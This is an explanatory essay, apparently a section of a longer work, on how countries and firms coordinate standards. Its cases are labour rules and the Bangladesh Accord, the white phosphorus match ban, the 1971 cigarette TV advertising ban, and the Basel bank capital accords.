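A country can sell goods abroad even if the people who made them worked twelve-hour shifts behind locked doors, so governments that protect their workers risk losing factories to countries that don't. Fear of this was one reason the 1919 peace conference created the International Labour Organization (ILO), which brings together governments, employers and unions. According to the preamble to its constitution, any nation's failure to adopt humane working conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. European governments also hoped to keep the peace with their workers after the Russian Revolution, according to E-International Relations.

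### Do countries undercut one another?

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country tended to cut its labour standards when other countries cut theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. A government can weaken enforcement without changing its labour code, for example by inspecting fewer factories.

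A link of this kind can lower standards without eliminating them. Suppose each of two countries responds to the other's cuts in protection by cutting half as much. If the first cuts 10 points for reasons of its own, the second cuts 5, the first then cuts another 2.5, and so on, until the cuts total about 13.3 points in the first country and 6.7 in the second. The same arithmetic applies when one of them raises its standards. Governments may also change their standards together because of a shared recession or political fashion, which is hard to separate from competition.

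*A Race to the Bottom?* (Olney, 2013) found that countries that weakened rules protecting employees' jobs attracted more foreign investment, especially the most mobile kinds. It also found signs that governments undercut one another to attract this investment.

Newer work is less pessimistic. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, proposes a model in which trade makes countries richer, and richer countries choose stricter standards than they would have without trade. Adding competitors can still push standards down, depending on who the competitors are. An earlier version (Im and McLaren, 2021) reported no strong evidence of an effect either way in preliminary data.

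All of this research has trouble measuring what workers experience. Janz and Messerschmidt point out that the usual data cover collective rights, such as the right to bargain through a union, and reveal little about safety or hours. A modest form of the fear behind the ILO seems justified. Weak standards abroad appear to pull down a country's own, but mostly through enforcement, which a treaty on the wording of laws would miss.

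### Matches without white phosphorus

In the nineteenth century most matches contained white phosphorus, which let people strike them on any rough surface. Factory workers who breathed the phosphorus fumes could develop phossy jaw, in which the jawbone rotted and often had to be removed. Safer red phosphorus was available, but it cost more, according to FindZebra's *Phossy Jaw*. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London factory that used only red phosphorus and paid about twice the usual wage. The factory lasted ten years before Bryant & May, a much larger match company, bought it.

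In 1898, two French chemists patented a better substitute, a match made with phosphorus sesquisulfide. It struck anywhere and didn't cause the disease. Bryant & May bought the British rights in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, and soon stopped using white phosphorus.

Seven European countries signed a convention in Bern in 1906 that banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Several had already banned the substance at home, so they gave up little by signing. The import ban protected their manufacturers from cheaper foreign matches, and it was easy to enforce because a chemist could detect white phosphorus in a match without anyone having to inspect the factory that made it.

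Other countries took much longer. Britain, which had preferred to regulate its factories, notified its accession in December 1908 (FCDO, 1909), and its own ban took effect in 1910. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* lists Canada as joining in 1914, Australia in 1919, Belgium in 1922 and China in 1923. The convention became binding on each country five years after it joined.

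The United States never joined. Congress doubted that the Constitution allowed it to ban a manufacturing process within a state, but it could levy taxes. In 1910 the economist John Andrews reported more than 100 cases of phossy jaw in American match factories. Another obstacle was that the Diamond Match Company, the largest American manufacturer, owned the US patent on the safe match, so a ban would have made its rivals depend on it. Diamond gave up the patent in 1911 after President Taft asked it to. The next year Congress taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, enough to make them unsaleable, and banned their import and export.

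The match industry was an unusually favourable case because the substitute worked as well as the original and the danger stayed in the product, where a customs officer could look for it. A customs officer inspecting a shirt cannot tell whether the factory that made it had locked fire exits.

### A government above the competitors

American states faced a similar problem. Cotton mills were moving from New England to the South, where wages were lower, and northern politicians worried that stricter laws would drive out more of them. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed young children, but the Supreme Court struck down the law two years later. Congress then tried taxing companies that used child labour, the method that had worked for matches, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922.

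The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 finally set a national minimum wage, at 25 cents an hour. It also required extra pay after 44 hours a week and barred most work by children under 16 in the industries it covered. The act banned shipping goods across state lines if their makers had broken these rules, so a Georgia sawmill could no longer legally undersell sawmills in other states by paying less than the minimum. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1941, in a case against a Georgia lumber company.

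Southern states couldn't veto the act or withdraw from it, but their members of Congress could still weaken it. The final version left out farm and domestic workers, who included a large share of the South's Black workforce. At first the act covered only about a fifth of American workers.

### Weak penalties and a temporary reward

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has little power to make countries follow its standards. Each government decides which conventions to ratify, and the United States has ratified only two of the ten the ILO calls fundamental. Experts review governments' reports and publish criticism. If a government ignores an official inquiry, the ILO can recommend that other members act against it. It first did so in 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar, and left each member to decide what to do. In 1996, trade ministers meeting in Singapore had declined to back the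 standards with trade penalties, because developing countries suspected that rich ones would use the penalties as an excuse to block imports.

In 1999 the United States offered to reward Cambodia for improving working conditions in its garment factories. Quotas limited how much clothing each country could sell in the United States, and Cambodia could earn an increase in its quota of up to 14 per cent a year, later 18 per cent. ILO inspectors visited the factories and reported what they found.

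The extra quota went to the country as a whole, so a factory could ignore the rules and free-ride on the others' improvements. Cambodia's government responded by giving export licences only to factories that admitted the inspectors.

The quotas ended at the start of 2005, and so did the reward. Inspections continued because foreign brands valued them and exporters still had to take part. But the ILO soon stopped naming factories that broke the rules, and didn't resume until 2014. In a 2012 study, Debra Ang and colleagues found that compliance had not fallen back to its original level, and that it was better in factories that supplied brands with a reputation to protect. Brands' concern for their reputations did less to protect political freedom. In 2020 the European Union withdrew tariff preferences from about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia over violations of political and labour rights.

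### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers sent the workers back in. A factory owner who paid for repairs when others didn't risked losing orders to cheaper factories, and a brand that paid its suppliers more had to compete with brands that paid less.

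Unions and brands responded with a contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Forty brands signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Campaigners quoted by Textile Focus said the brands accepted independent oversight, agreed to pay prices that made safe factories affordable, and promised to stop buying from any factory that refused to operate safely.

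Acting together gave the brands more power over suppliers. Suppose a factory earns a profit of 10 from each of ten buyers, and repairs would cost 30. If one buyer threatens to leave unless the owner makes the repairs, he loses less by letting it go, but if four make the same threat, he stands to lose 40 and is better off making the repairs.

The contract also let unions take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, with one brand agreeing to pay $2.3 million. The Accord published each factory's progress and a list of non-compliant suppliers, as Just Style reported, so a brand couldn't easily claim ignorance.

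By late 2017 the factories had completed 80 per cent of the required repairs, and nearly 95 per cent of factories had removed lockable exits, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. The share of repairs completed was still about 80 per cent in 2026, partly because inspectors keep finding new hazards. Follow-up inspections had found 60,413 of the 156,325 hazards on record in June 2026, according to the RMG Sustainability Council, the body of brands, unions and factory owners that now runs the inspections.

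The average also hides large differences. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives the share of repairs that inspectors had verified by the end of March.

| Type of hazard | Verified repairs, per cent |
|---|---|
| Electrical | 92 |
| Exits and escape routes | 74 |
| Structural | 72 |
| Fire alarms and detection | 54 |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 52 |

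Factories have therefore been slowest to install alarms and sprinklers, which could save many lives in a fire. Inspectors were stricter with dangerous boilers. Of the 531 boilers with critical faults, owners repaired 59 per cent and shut down the rest. These figures measure hazards, so they can't show how many deaths the repairs prevented.

### What safety costs

The Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, estimated that making Bangladesh's factories safe would cost 3 billion dollars (Claims Journal, 2013). Spread over five years, that is 600 million a year, or just under 3 per cent of the roughly 21.5 billion dollars of clothing Bangladesh exported in the year to June 2013. The industry as a whole could afford this, but a single factory with a thin profit margin could lose its customers by charging 3 per cent more than its neighbours.

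Experimental evidence on costs comes from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel group of mostly American buyers that had no binding contract with unions. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 buyers that had committed to enforce the rule. Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories for enforcement and compared them with the rest.

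Enforcement made factories more likely to follow the law. It also improved safety by an amount that Boudreau describes as small but statistically significant, and it did not reduce wages, employment or output per worker. But badly managed factories didn't improve, and Boudreau found that their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A committee also costs far less than a sprinkler system, and an experiment within one country can't show whether stricter rules would drive buyers to other countries.

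The harder objection to international standards is that they can put poor workers out of work. In a 1997 essay, the economist Paul Krugman argued that badly paid factory work was still better than many people's alternatives, such as scavenging on a rubbish dump. The Fair Labor Standards Act had caused such job losses decades earlier, when it applied the mainland's minimum wage to Puerto Rico, where many needleworkers earned much less. Congress responded by allowing lower rates there in 1940.

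The size of the loss depends on what the standard requires and who else has to meet it. ILO conventions don't set a single global wage, and unlocking a fire exit costs much less than doubling pay. If only Bangladesh had to charge 3 per cent more for a shirt, a brand could move its entire order elsewhere, whereas if every exporting country had to, shoppers might buy slightly fewer shirts.

Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse tested the objection in Indonesia, where activists campaigned against sweatshops in the 1990s while the minimum wage doubled. In their 2010 study, the higher minimum wage reduced employment among unskilled workers. The campaigns raised wages in the factories they targeted without a similar overall loss of jobs. Some of those factories closed, but others grew.

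Pay remains harder to settle than safety in Bangladesh. Republic World's *Bangladesh Agrees New Garment Workers' Pay Scale From December* reports that in November 2026 garment workers were striking for a monthly minimum of 30,000 taka, up from 12,500, while manufacturers complained of rising costs and stronger regional competition. Selim Raihan, an economist at the University of Dhaka, thought the industry could absorb a large increase if factories became more productive and foreign buyers paid fairer prices.

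### Keeping the Accord alive

Bangladeshi factory owners resented an inspectorate run by foreign brands and unions. After a court ordered the Accord to stop operating in Bangladesh, the owners agreed to a transition, and the new council took over inspections in 2020. When the brands' obligations were about to expire in 2021, the brands and the factory owners both favoured a replacement that wasn't legally binding, according to Inside Retail Asia's *A new accord to protect garment workers is in effect* (2021). The unions refused to sign one and won a new binding agreement. *BGMEA says it wasn't part of talks on new Bangladesh safety pact* (2021) reported that the president of the main factory owners' association said the agreement would "not hold in Bangladesh".

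The agreement held and spread to Pakistan. In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that 300 brands had signed, the most ever. By its own count, its Bangladesh programme covered 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers at the end of that month. But membership is still voluntary. When the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal in January 2026, four brands, including Hugo Boss, said they did not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026).

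The Bangladesh agreement runs until 31 December 2026. In April the International Accord said that brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal and that hundreds of factories still had unrepaired hazards. By mid-November it had not announced a new agreement. The programme does not cover factories that supply no member brand. These apparently included the premises in Dhaka's Mirpur district where a fire killed at least 16 people trapped behind locked exits.

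### What remains of the European law

The European Union tried to close this gap with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which requires large companies to look for and prevent abuses in their supply chains, whether or not they have signed anything. Before it took effect, companies and several governments complained that it would make Europe less competitive. In February 2026 the EU published a much narrower version.

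| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Common rule on victims' right to sue | Yes | No |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

Crowell & Moring's *EU Sustainability Reporting Revamp* (2026) describes the deletions. Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published* (2026) reports that foreign companies remain covered if they sell more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. This limits the advantage they could gain over European rivals. Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

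Removing the common rule on lawsuits shifts the competition to member states within the EU. *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (Rühl, 2026) argues that member states should let victims sue anyway. But a country that does so alone exposes its companies to claims that rivals elsewhere in the EU may not face. Germany faces a similar choice about its own supply-chain law, which covers many more companies than the revised directive (National Law Review, *Reform of European Sustainability Regulation*, 2026).

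Trade agreements could put pressure on exporting countries directly, but only four of those the EU has concluded since 2022 allow sanctions for serious breaches of labour and climate commitments, according to *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026). García Esteban recommends a method from the United States-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, under which a government can suspend low tariffs for a single factory that denies its workers the right to organise, while other factories in the same country keep their access to the market.

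## Regulation that rival firms welcomed

Bangladesh's factory owners resented outside inspectors, and many European companies lobbied to narrow the supply-chain law. But companies sometimes ask a government to forbid something they all do, which makes sense if each does it mainly because the others do.

### Hockey players without helmets

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, an ice hockey player for the Boston Bruins. Like most professionals at the time, he wasn't wearing a helmet. The economist Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with *Newsweek*'s account of why players went without. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted it was foolish not to wear one, but said that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."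 Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anyone said, but he didn't.

A rule requiring helmets removes the disadvantage of wearing one, because opponents have to wear them too. It also ends the ridicule because, as Schelling pointed out, nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. The rule doesn't help a player who just dislikes how he looks in a helmet.

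A column in the Taipei Times (2005) claims that players almost always support a helmet rule in secret ballots, which would be better evidence than a few remarks to a magazine. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, when most players already wore them, but exempted those already in the league.

Schelling also asked how many people must hold back together before they gain by it, even if everyone else carries on. In the four-player token game, the answer was three.

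### Cigarettes on television

In the 1960s, six companies sold more than 99 per cent of American cigarettes. The political scientist Gideon Doron wrote in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979) that they competed mostly through advertising. A company earned only about 1.5 cents a pack, so a one-cent price cut would have cost it two-thirds of its profit.

A Philip Morris executive said that television advertising was meant to get smokers to switch brands, not to create new smokers. Tobacco companies had reason to say this, but some independent evidence supports the claim. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971, though it did stimulate competition between companies before then. Such figures could still miss a slow effect on children, who were a large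 part of the broadcast audience.

Suppose six equal companies each earn 60 before advertising costs, and a television campaign costs 40. Each company that advertises takes 10 in earnings from each company that doesn't.

| Companies that stop advertising | Each that stops earns | Each that advertises earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 |
| 6 | 60 | – |

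The six companies would each triple their earnings if they all stopped advertising, but a company that stopped alone would lose half its earnings. Three is the smallest number of companies that could gain by stopping while the rest continued. Even then, any one of the three could raise its earnings from 30 to 40 by advertising again.

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials also had to give time to the case against smoking. From 1968 to 1970, anti-smoking messages received airtime worth about $50 million a year. A company's commercials could still win customers from its rivals, but they now also helped keep anti-smoking messages on the air, which drove customers away from all six companies.

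In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies were ready to stop advertising cigarettes on television and radio. They would do so at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, or by September 1970 at the latest, according to Time's *Tobacco*. Congress instead banned the commercials from January 1971. Six radio companies challenged the ban and lost. Gasch (1971) held for the majority in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* that Congress could single out broadcasting, partly because it reached so many young people.

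### Why the companies needed a law

Cullman had asked Congress to exempt the companies from competition law. Without an exemption, broadcasters might sue them for conspiring to stop buying airtime, and American law allows the victims of such a conspiracy to claim three times their losses. The broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials, opposed the exemption. The largest cigarette companies also knew they risked prosecution, because the Supreme Court had upheld their convictions for conspiracy in 1946.

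An exemption would not have stopped companies from cheating. A company could secretly give shops discounts or pay them to display its brands, even though it could not hide advertising on national television. Companies could also defect openly, as Lorillard did in 1966 when it left the voluntary advertising code they had adopted in 1964.

Newcomers were a further problem. In the example above, once all six companies stop advertising, a seventh could start a campaign, take 10 from each of them and keep 20 after paying for it. A private agreement among the six would not bind this newcomer. A law is more dependable because it would, but for the same reason it can also protect established companies from competition.

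### The carmakers accused of waiting for one another

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment for cars. The carmakers had agreed to share their patents on this equipment royalty-free. According to the government, they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them and not to publicise their own progress.

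Under California's law, the state would require exhaust controls on new cars once it had approved at least two workable devices, so each carmaker had reason to worry that a rival's success could impose costs on it. The carmakers told the state they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers found they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

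The carmakers denied the charges and settled later in 1969, under a court order that barred such agreements. There was no trial, so no court decided how much the alleged conspiracy had delayed cleaner cars. In a later European case, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler admitted agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

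Both industries had agreed, or wanted to agree, to limit competition. Cigarette companies were spending money largely to take customers from one another, whereas carmakers competing on pollution control would have been spending it to give everyone cleaner air. Whether such an agreement helps the public therefore depends on who benefits from the competition it ends.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company may also support a rule that raises its own costs because it raises its competitors' costs more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in 1983 and called it raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new rule costs every cigarette company 10 million dollars a year. A company that sells a billion packs would pay 1 cent a pack, while one that sells 50 million would pay 20 cents. If the smaller company has to raise its prices or close, the larger one may gain more than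 the rule costs it. American match companies had feared something similar when Diamond owned the patent on the safe match.

Economist Bruce Yandle described the politics of such rules in the same year, using laws against Sunday alcohol sales as his example. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were shut. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. In the cigarette case, health campaigners were the Baptists and the tobacco companies were the bootleggers. People have similar suspicions about chemical companies that supported the ozone treaty and AI companies that ask for regulation.

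A rule can be good even if people support it for selfish reasons. Someone judging a rule can learn more from its effects and details than from its supporters' motives.

| What to check | A rule that ends a wasteful contest | A rule that protects established companies |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Companies save money without just moving the contest elsewhere | Companies may save money, but newcomers lose a way to compete |
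| Entry | New companies can still win customers | Established companies become harder to challenge |
| Prices | Customers share in the savings | Prices rise faster than costs |
| Harm | The harm that justified the rule falls | It stays the same or grows |
| Details | The rule binds all companies alike | The rule includes exemptions or blocks stricter rules |

The tests can conflict. Higher cigarette prices are bad for people who keep smoking, but they also persuade some people to smoke less.

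### Did the ban save money?

The companies' advertising spending fell at first. Some of the money moved to newspapers and magazines, but by Doron's figures they spent $80 million less in 1971 than in 1970. Their spending stayed below its earlier average for the next five years.

*The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) compares the industry's costs from 1963 to 2002 with the lowest costs at which it could have made and sold the same quantity of cigarettes. On average, about 20 per cent of its costs were unnecessary before the ban, and about 10 per cent from 1971 to 1986. From 1987 to 1998 the figure rose to about 23 per cent, as companies shifted to competing heavily through price promotions and discounts, which the law didn't cover. This did make cigarettes cheaper for smokers. The estimates use only eight years of data from before the ban, and they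 can't fully separate the ban's effect from other changes in the industry.

Iwasaki and Tremblay conclude that the ban on TV cigarette advertising benefited the cigarette companies. Eckard's *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) had also found that the ban reduced competition, and reported a significant rise in profits. In 1988 Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin reached a similar conclusion from share prices. But two later studies of share prices, including Lamdin's *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999), found no such benefit.

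Share-price studies test for unusual movements when investors learn about a new rule, but in this case the news came out gradually, so the result can depend on which dates a researcher chooses. In 1968 the investment firm Smith, Barney predicted that a ban would raise the companies' earnings per share by roughly 25 to more than 60 per cent. The FCC proposed a ban in early 1969, and the companies made their offer that summer. A rise in share prices might also mean only that investors had feared something worse.

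### Did it keep out newcomers?

Doron argued that a new company would find it extremely difficult to enter the market without national advertising. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) supports this, as it found that smokers were more likely to stay with their usual brand after the ban. Similarly, *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that Quebec's ban on advertising to children helped older, better-known cereals at the expense of newer ones.

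The ban on cigarette advertising doesn't fully explain the lack of new competitors, because the six companies already controlled almost the whole market before it took effect. Earlier regulation may have helped them keep that control. A history of cigarette advertising from the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, says that smaller companies used to attack larger ones with blunt health claims. These attacks hurt the industry as a whole, and the history argues that they would have continued without government regulation.

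### Did people smoke less?

Americans smoked 549 billion cigarettes in 1967, 529 billion in 1969 and 536 billion in 1970, and officials projected 546 billion for 1971. J. Skelly Wright, who dissented in the radio companies' case, blamed the rise on the loss of the anti-smoking messages. He thought cigarette commercials had left the air at the start of 1970, a year before they did. Stations were therefore still broadcasting both the commercials and the anti-smoking messages in 1970, the first year of the rise.

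Sales kept rising after the ban, by an average of 2.5 per cent a year for five years. Part of this increase came from population growth, since the average person smoked only slightly more than before. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (Johnson, 1988) reports that a 1972 study by James Hamilton found the ban had no significant effect on total demand. Hamilton also estimated that anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking by much more than advertising had increased it. If so, removing both could increase smoking.

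Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that advertising bans do reduce smoking, because they weaken competition and so raise prices. If they are right, the ban may have protected both the companies and some smokers' health. Broader bans seem to work better, because they leave companies fewer places to advertise. Saffer and Chaloupka, in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimate from international data that a comprehensive set of bans can reduce tobacco consumption by 6.3 per cent.

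### What else was in the law

The act also stopped states from imposing stricter rules on cigarette advertising and packaging, and delayed a federal plan to require health warnings in advertisements. Wright called it a "dramatic legislative coup for the tobacco industry." But the companies had made their offer under pressure from the FCC, which was already threatening to take their commercials off the air. *Time* described the offer as close to an unconditional surrender.

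The contest between the companies could have ended without these concessions and without the loss of free airtime for anti-smoking messages. That airtime lapsed because stations no longer had cigarette commercials to balance. In 1969 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission suggested that broadcasters keep giving the messages free time after the commercials stopped. The companies would still have saved the cost of competing on television, but they would have continued to face messages that were probably reducing smoking.

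## Using access to large markets: bank capital rules and the global minimum tax

Congress could ban broadcast advertising by all the American cigarette companies, but no legislature has authority over all the world's banks and multinational companies, which can choose among governments. For bank capital and corporate tax, governments with large markets set a minimum standard and made it unprofitable for other countries to stay below it. The seal treaty's members had done something similar in 1911, when they closed the main fur markets to illegal skins.

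### Why a country might want thinly funded banks

A bank's capital is the funding it gets from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that lends 100, using 8 of capital and 92 of borrowed money, can lose up to 8 on bad loans and still repay its depositors. With only 3 of capital, it could lose no more than 3 and still repay them.

Capital costs a bank more than deposits because shareholders take more risk and expect a higher return. Suppose shareholders want 15 per cent a year and depositors 5 per cent. Lending 100 then costs the bank 5.8 a year if 8 of it comes from capital and the rest from deposits, but 5.3 if 3 comes from capital. The bank with less capital can therefore lend more cheaply and take its rival's customers.

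In principle, investors should charge a riskier bank more to borrow, but they have less reason to if they expect its government to rescue it. In June 1987 the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to nine large Japanese banks, even though they had less capital for their size than most of their American and British rivals.

A regulator that requires less capital helps its country's banks win business, while foreigners may bear some of the losses if a bank fails. When West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt in June 1974, foreign banks had already paid it for currency they never received. The central banks of the Group of Ten rich countries responded by setting up a committee of bank supervisors in Basel. The committee had no legal powers, and any member could block a decision.

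### The 1988 ratio on a simple balance sheet

After years of talks, the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision agreed on a common minimum for banks operating internationally. They had to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. The aims, set out in the committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), were to make the banking system sounder and to reduce unfair competition between banks from different countries.

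The table works out the ratio for a bank with assets of 1,000. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and OECD government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 570 |

The bank needs capital of

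$$0.08 \times 570 = 45.6.$$

At least half of this, 22.8, had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and published reserves. The rest could include weaker forms, such as long-term debt that the bank would repay only after paying its depositors. A bank with 1,000 in company loans would need 80 in capital, and one with only OECD government bonds would need none.

### Pressure through New York and London

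The push for a common rule came from the United States, where loans to Latin America had put the largest banks in danger. The nine biggest had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140 per cent of their capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Congress agreed to put more money into the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors, but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks. The banks protested that they would lose more business to foreign competitors, particularly Japanese ones, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement.

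The Basel committee had made little progress because its members could not agree on what counted as capital. In September 1986 Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, raised the matter directly with the governor of the Bank of England. In January 1987 the two central banks announced a joint standard and invited other countries to adopt it.

Together they supervised the world's two most important international banking centres. Japanese banks, which made more than a third of all international loans, took the announcement as a threat to shut them out of New York and London if Japan refused to join. They disliked the proposal, but losing access to those markets would have been disastrous for their business abroad.

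Japan still had enough bargaining power to change the terms. Its banks had large unrealised gains on shares in other companies, and they wanted to count 70 per cent of these gains as capital. The American and British negotiators at first refused to count any, because share prices could fall. The negotiators eventually agreed to count 45 per cent, but only as supplementary capital.

Germany objected that the definition of capital was too lax. It agreed not to block the accord after winning a tighter definition of core capital and a low risk weight for Pfandbriefe, a type of bond that German banks issue against mortgages. These concessions resembled the side payments in the seal treaty.

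### A shared interest or a bill for Japan?

Scholars disagree about what the agreement achieved. Kapstein (1989) argued in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* that new financial instruments and practices had left national regulators largely unable to monitor the safety of global banks. Each regulator wanted safer banks but was reluctant to put its own banks at a disadvantage. On this reading, the United States and Britain led the others out of a trap, and everyone gained from a more stable system.

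Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the bank capital rules produced no joint gains. In their view, American policymakers wanted to solve a political problem at home by shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones, and Japan agreed only because the United States used its market power to take away the option of carrying on as before.

Suppose Japan's banks earn 10 a year under the old rules, 7 under a common standard, and 4 if they lose access to New York and London. Japan would not willingly exchange 10 for 7. But once the United States and Britain make access depend on adopting the standard, Japan can no longer get 10, so it will accept 7 to avoid 4. Its signature shows only that it expected to do better by joining than by refusing, and it may still be worse off than before.

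Other evidence suggests that Japan expected to do better than this. Quillin's *Implementation of the Basel Accord in Japan* argues that Japanese officials had a large influence on the final text and that financial markets saw the accord as a victory for Japanese banks. Share prices were soaring in Tokyo, so the banks could raise new capital cheaply. Japan's finance ministry had tried to impose stricter capital rules earlier in the decade, but the banks had blocked them. Foreign pressure helped the ministry overcome their resistance.

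The accord did cause trouble for Japanese banks later. Tokyo's main share index fell from nearly 39,000 at the end of 1989 to less than half that within a few years, and the banks' unrealised gains shrank with it. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that the average capital ratio of Japan's large city banks would be 8.1 per cent with the index at 22,500 and 7.4 per cent with it at 18,500. These losses are weak evidence of an American plan, because the Japanese side had insisted on counting the gains.

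The United States and Britain seem to have used access to their markets to pressure other countries into moving faster. But the claim that there were no joint gains looks too strong, because Japanese regulators also wanted stricter rules, and investors at the time did not expect the rules to hurt Japanese banks.

The accord also spread well beyond the countries that negotiated it. According to Quillin's *The political economy of the negotiation of the 1988 Basel Accord*, more than 100 countries had adopted it by the late 1990s, although nobody could enforce it. Regulators wanted others to see that they were applying it, and this desire can lead countries to adopt rules that suit them badly. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) studied poorer countries that were adopting later, more complex versions of the accord even though their banks were mostly small and domestic.

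### Competition inside the ratio

Major banks in the Group of Ten raised their average capital ratio from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, according to a working paper from the Basel committee. But a bank could also raise its ratio, or earn more on the same capital, by exploiting the risk weights.

Loans of 100 to a very safe company and to a heavily indebted start-up each required 8 of capital. If the safe loan earned a profit of 1 a year and the risky one 3, their returns on capital were 12.5 and 37.5 per cent. The rule therefore encouraged banks to take more risk within each category.

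Banks could also turn loans into securities and sell them to investors. If the bank in the table sold its safest 200 of company loans, its required capital would fall by 16, to 29.6, but its remaining company loans would be riskier on average. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used to reduce capital requirements in such ways amounted to more than 25 per cent of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

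Oatley concluded that the accord might have made banks less safe. He recommended that countries agree only on broad principles, write their own detailed rules and submit them to international review. National rules would be quicker to correct, but each regulator would again be tempted to go easy on its own banks.

The committee instead gave banks more control over how their risks were measured. From 1996 they could use their own models to estimate possible trading losses, and regulators multiplied the result by three as a precaution. Basel II, a new accord published in 2004, let banks use their own models for loans as well. If a model halved the average weight on the company loans in the table, the bank's required capital would fall by 16 with no change to its loans.

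The new method favoured banks that could afford sophisticated models. *Distributional Consequences* (Lall 2014) describes intense battles within the banking industry over who would gain from Basel II and its successor. In 2013 the Basel committee reported on a test in which 32 large banks assessed many of the same borrowers. In the most extreme cases, differences between their models could move a 10 per cent capital ratio up or down by 2 percentage points.

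### Basel III, and waiting for Washington

Mario Draghi, later president of the European Central Bank, called the shortcomings of Basel II one of the major factors in the 2008 financial crisis, as Jeric recounts in *Managing risks, preventing crises*. Those shortcomings can't explain the whole crisis, since most American banks had not yet switched to Basel II. Basel III, agreed in 2010, required more capital of better quality. Banks now need common equity, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, equal to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. With the same risk weights, the bank in the table would need 39.9 of common equity, compared with 22.8 of core capital under the 1988 rule.

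Basel III also limits what a bank can gain from low risk weights. Core capital has to be at least 3 per cent of assets, unweighted for risk, which is 30 for this bank. A rule added in 2017 prevents a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard formula. If the formula gives 570 and the bank's model gives 300, the bank has to use 413.

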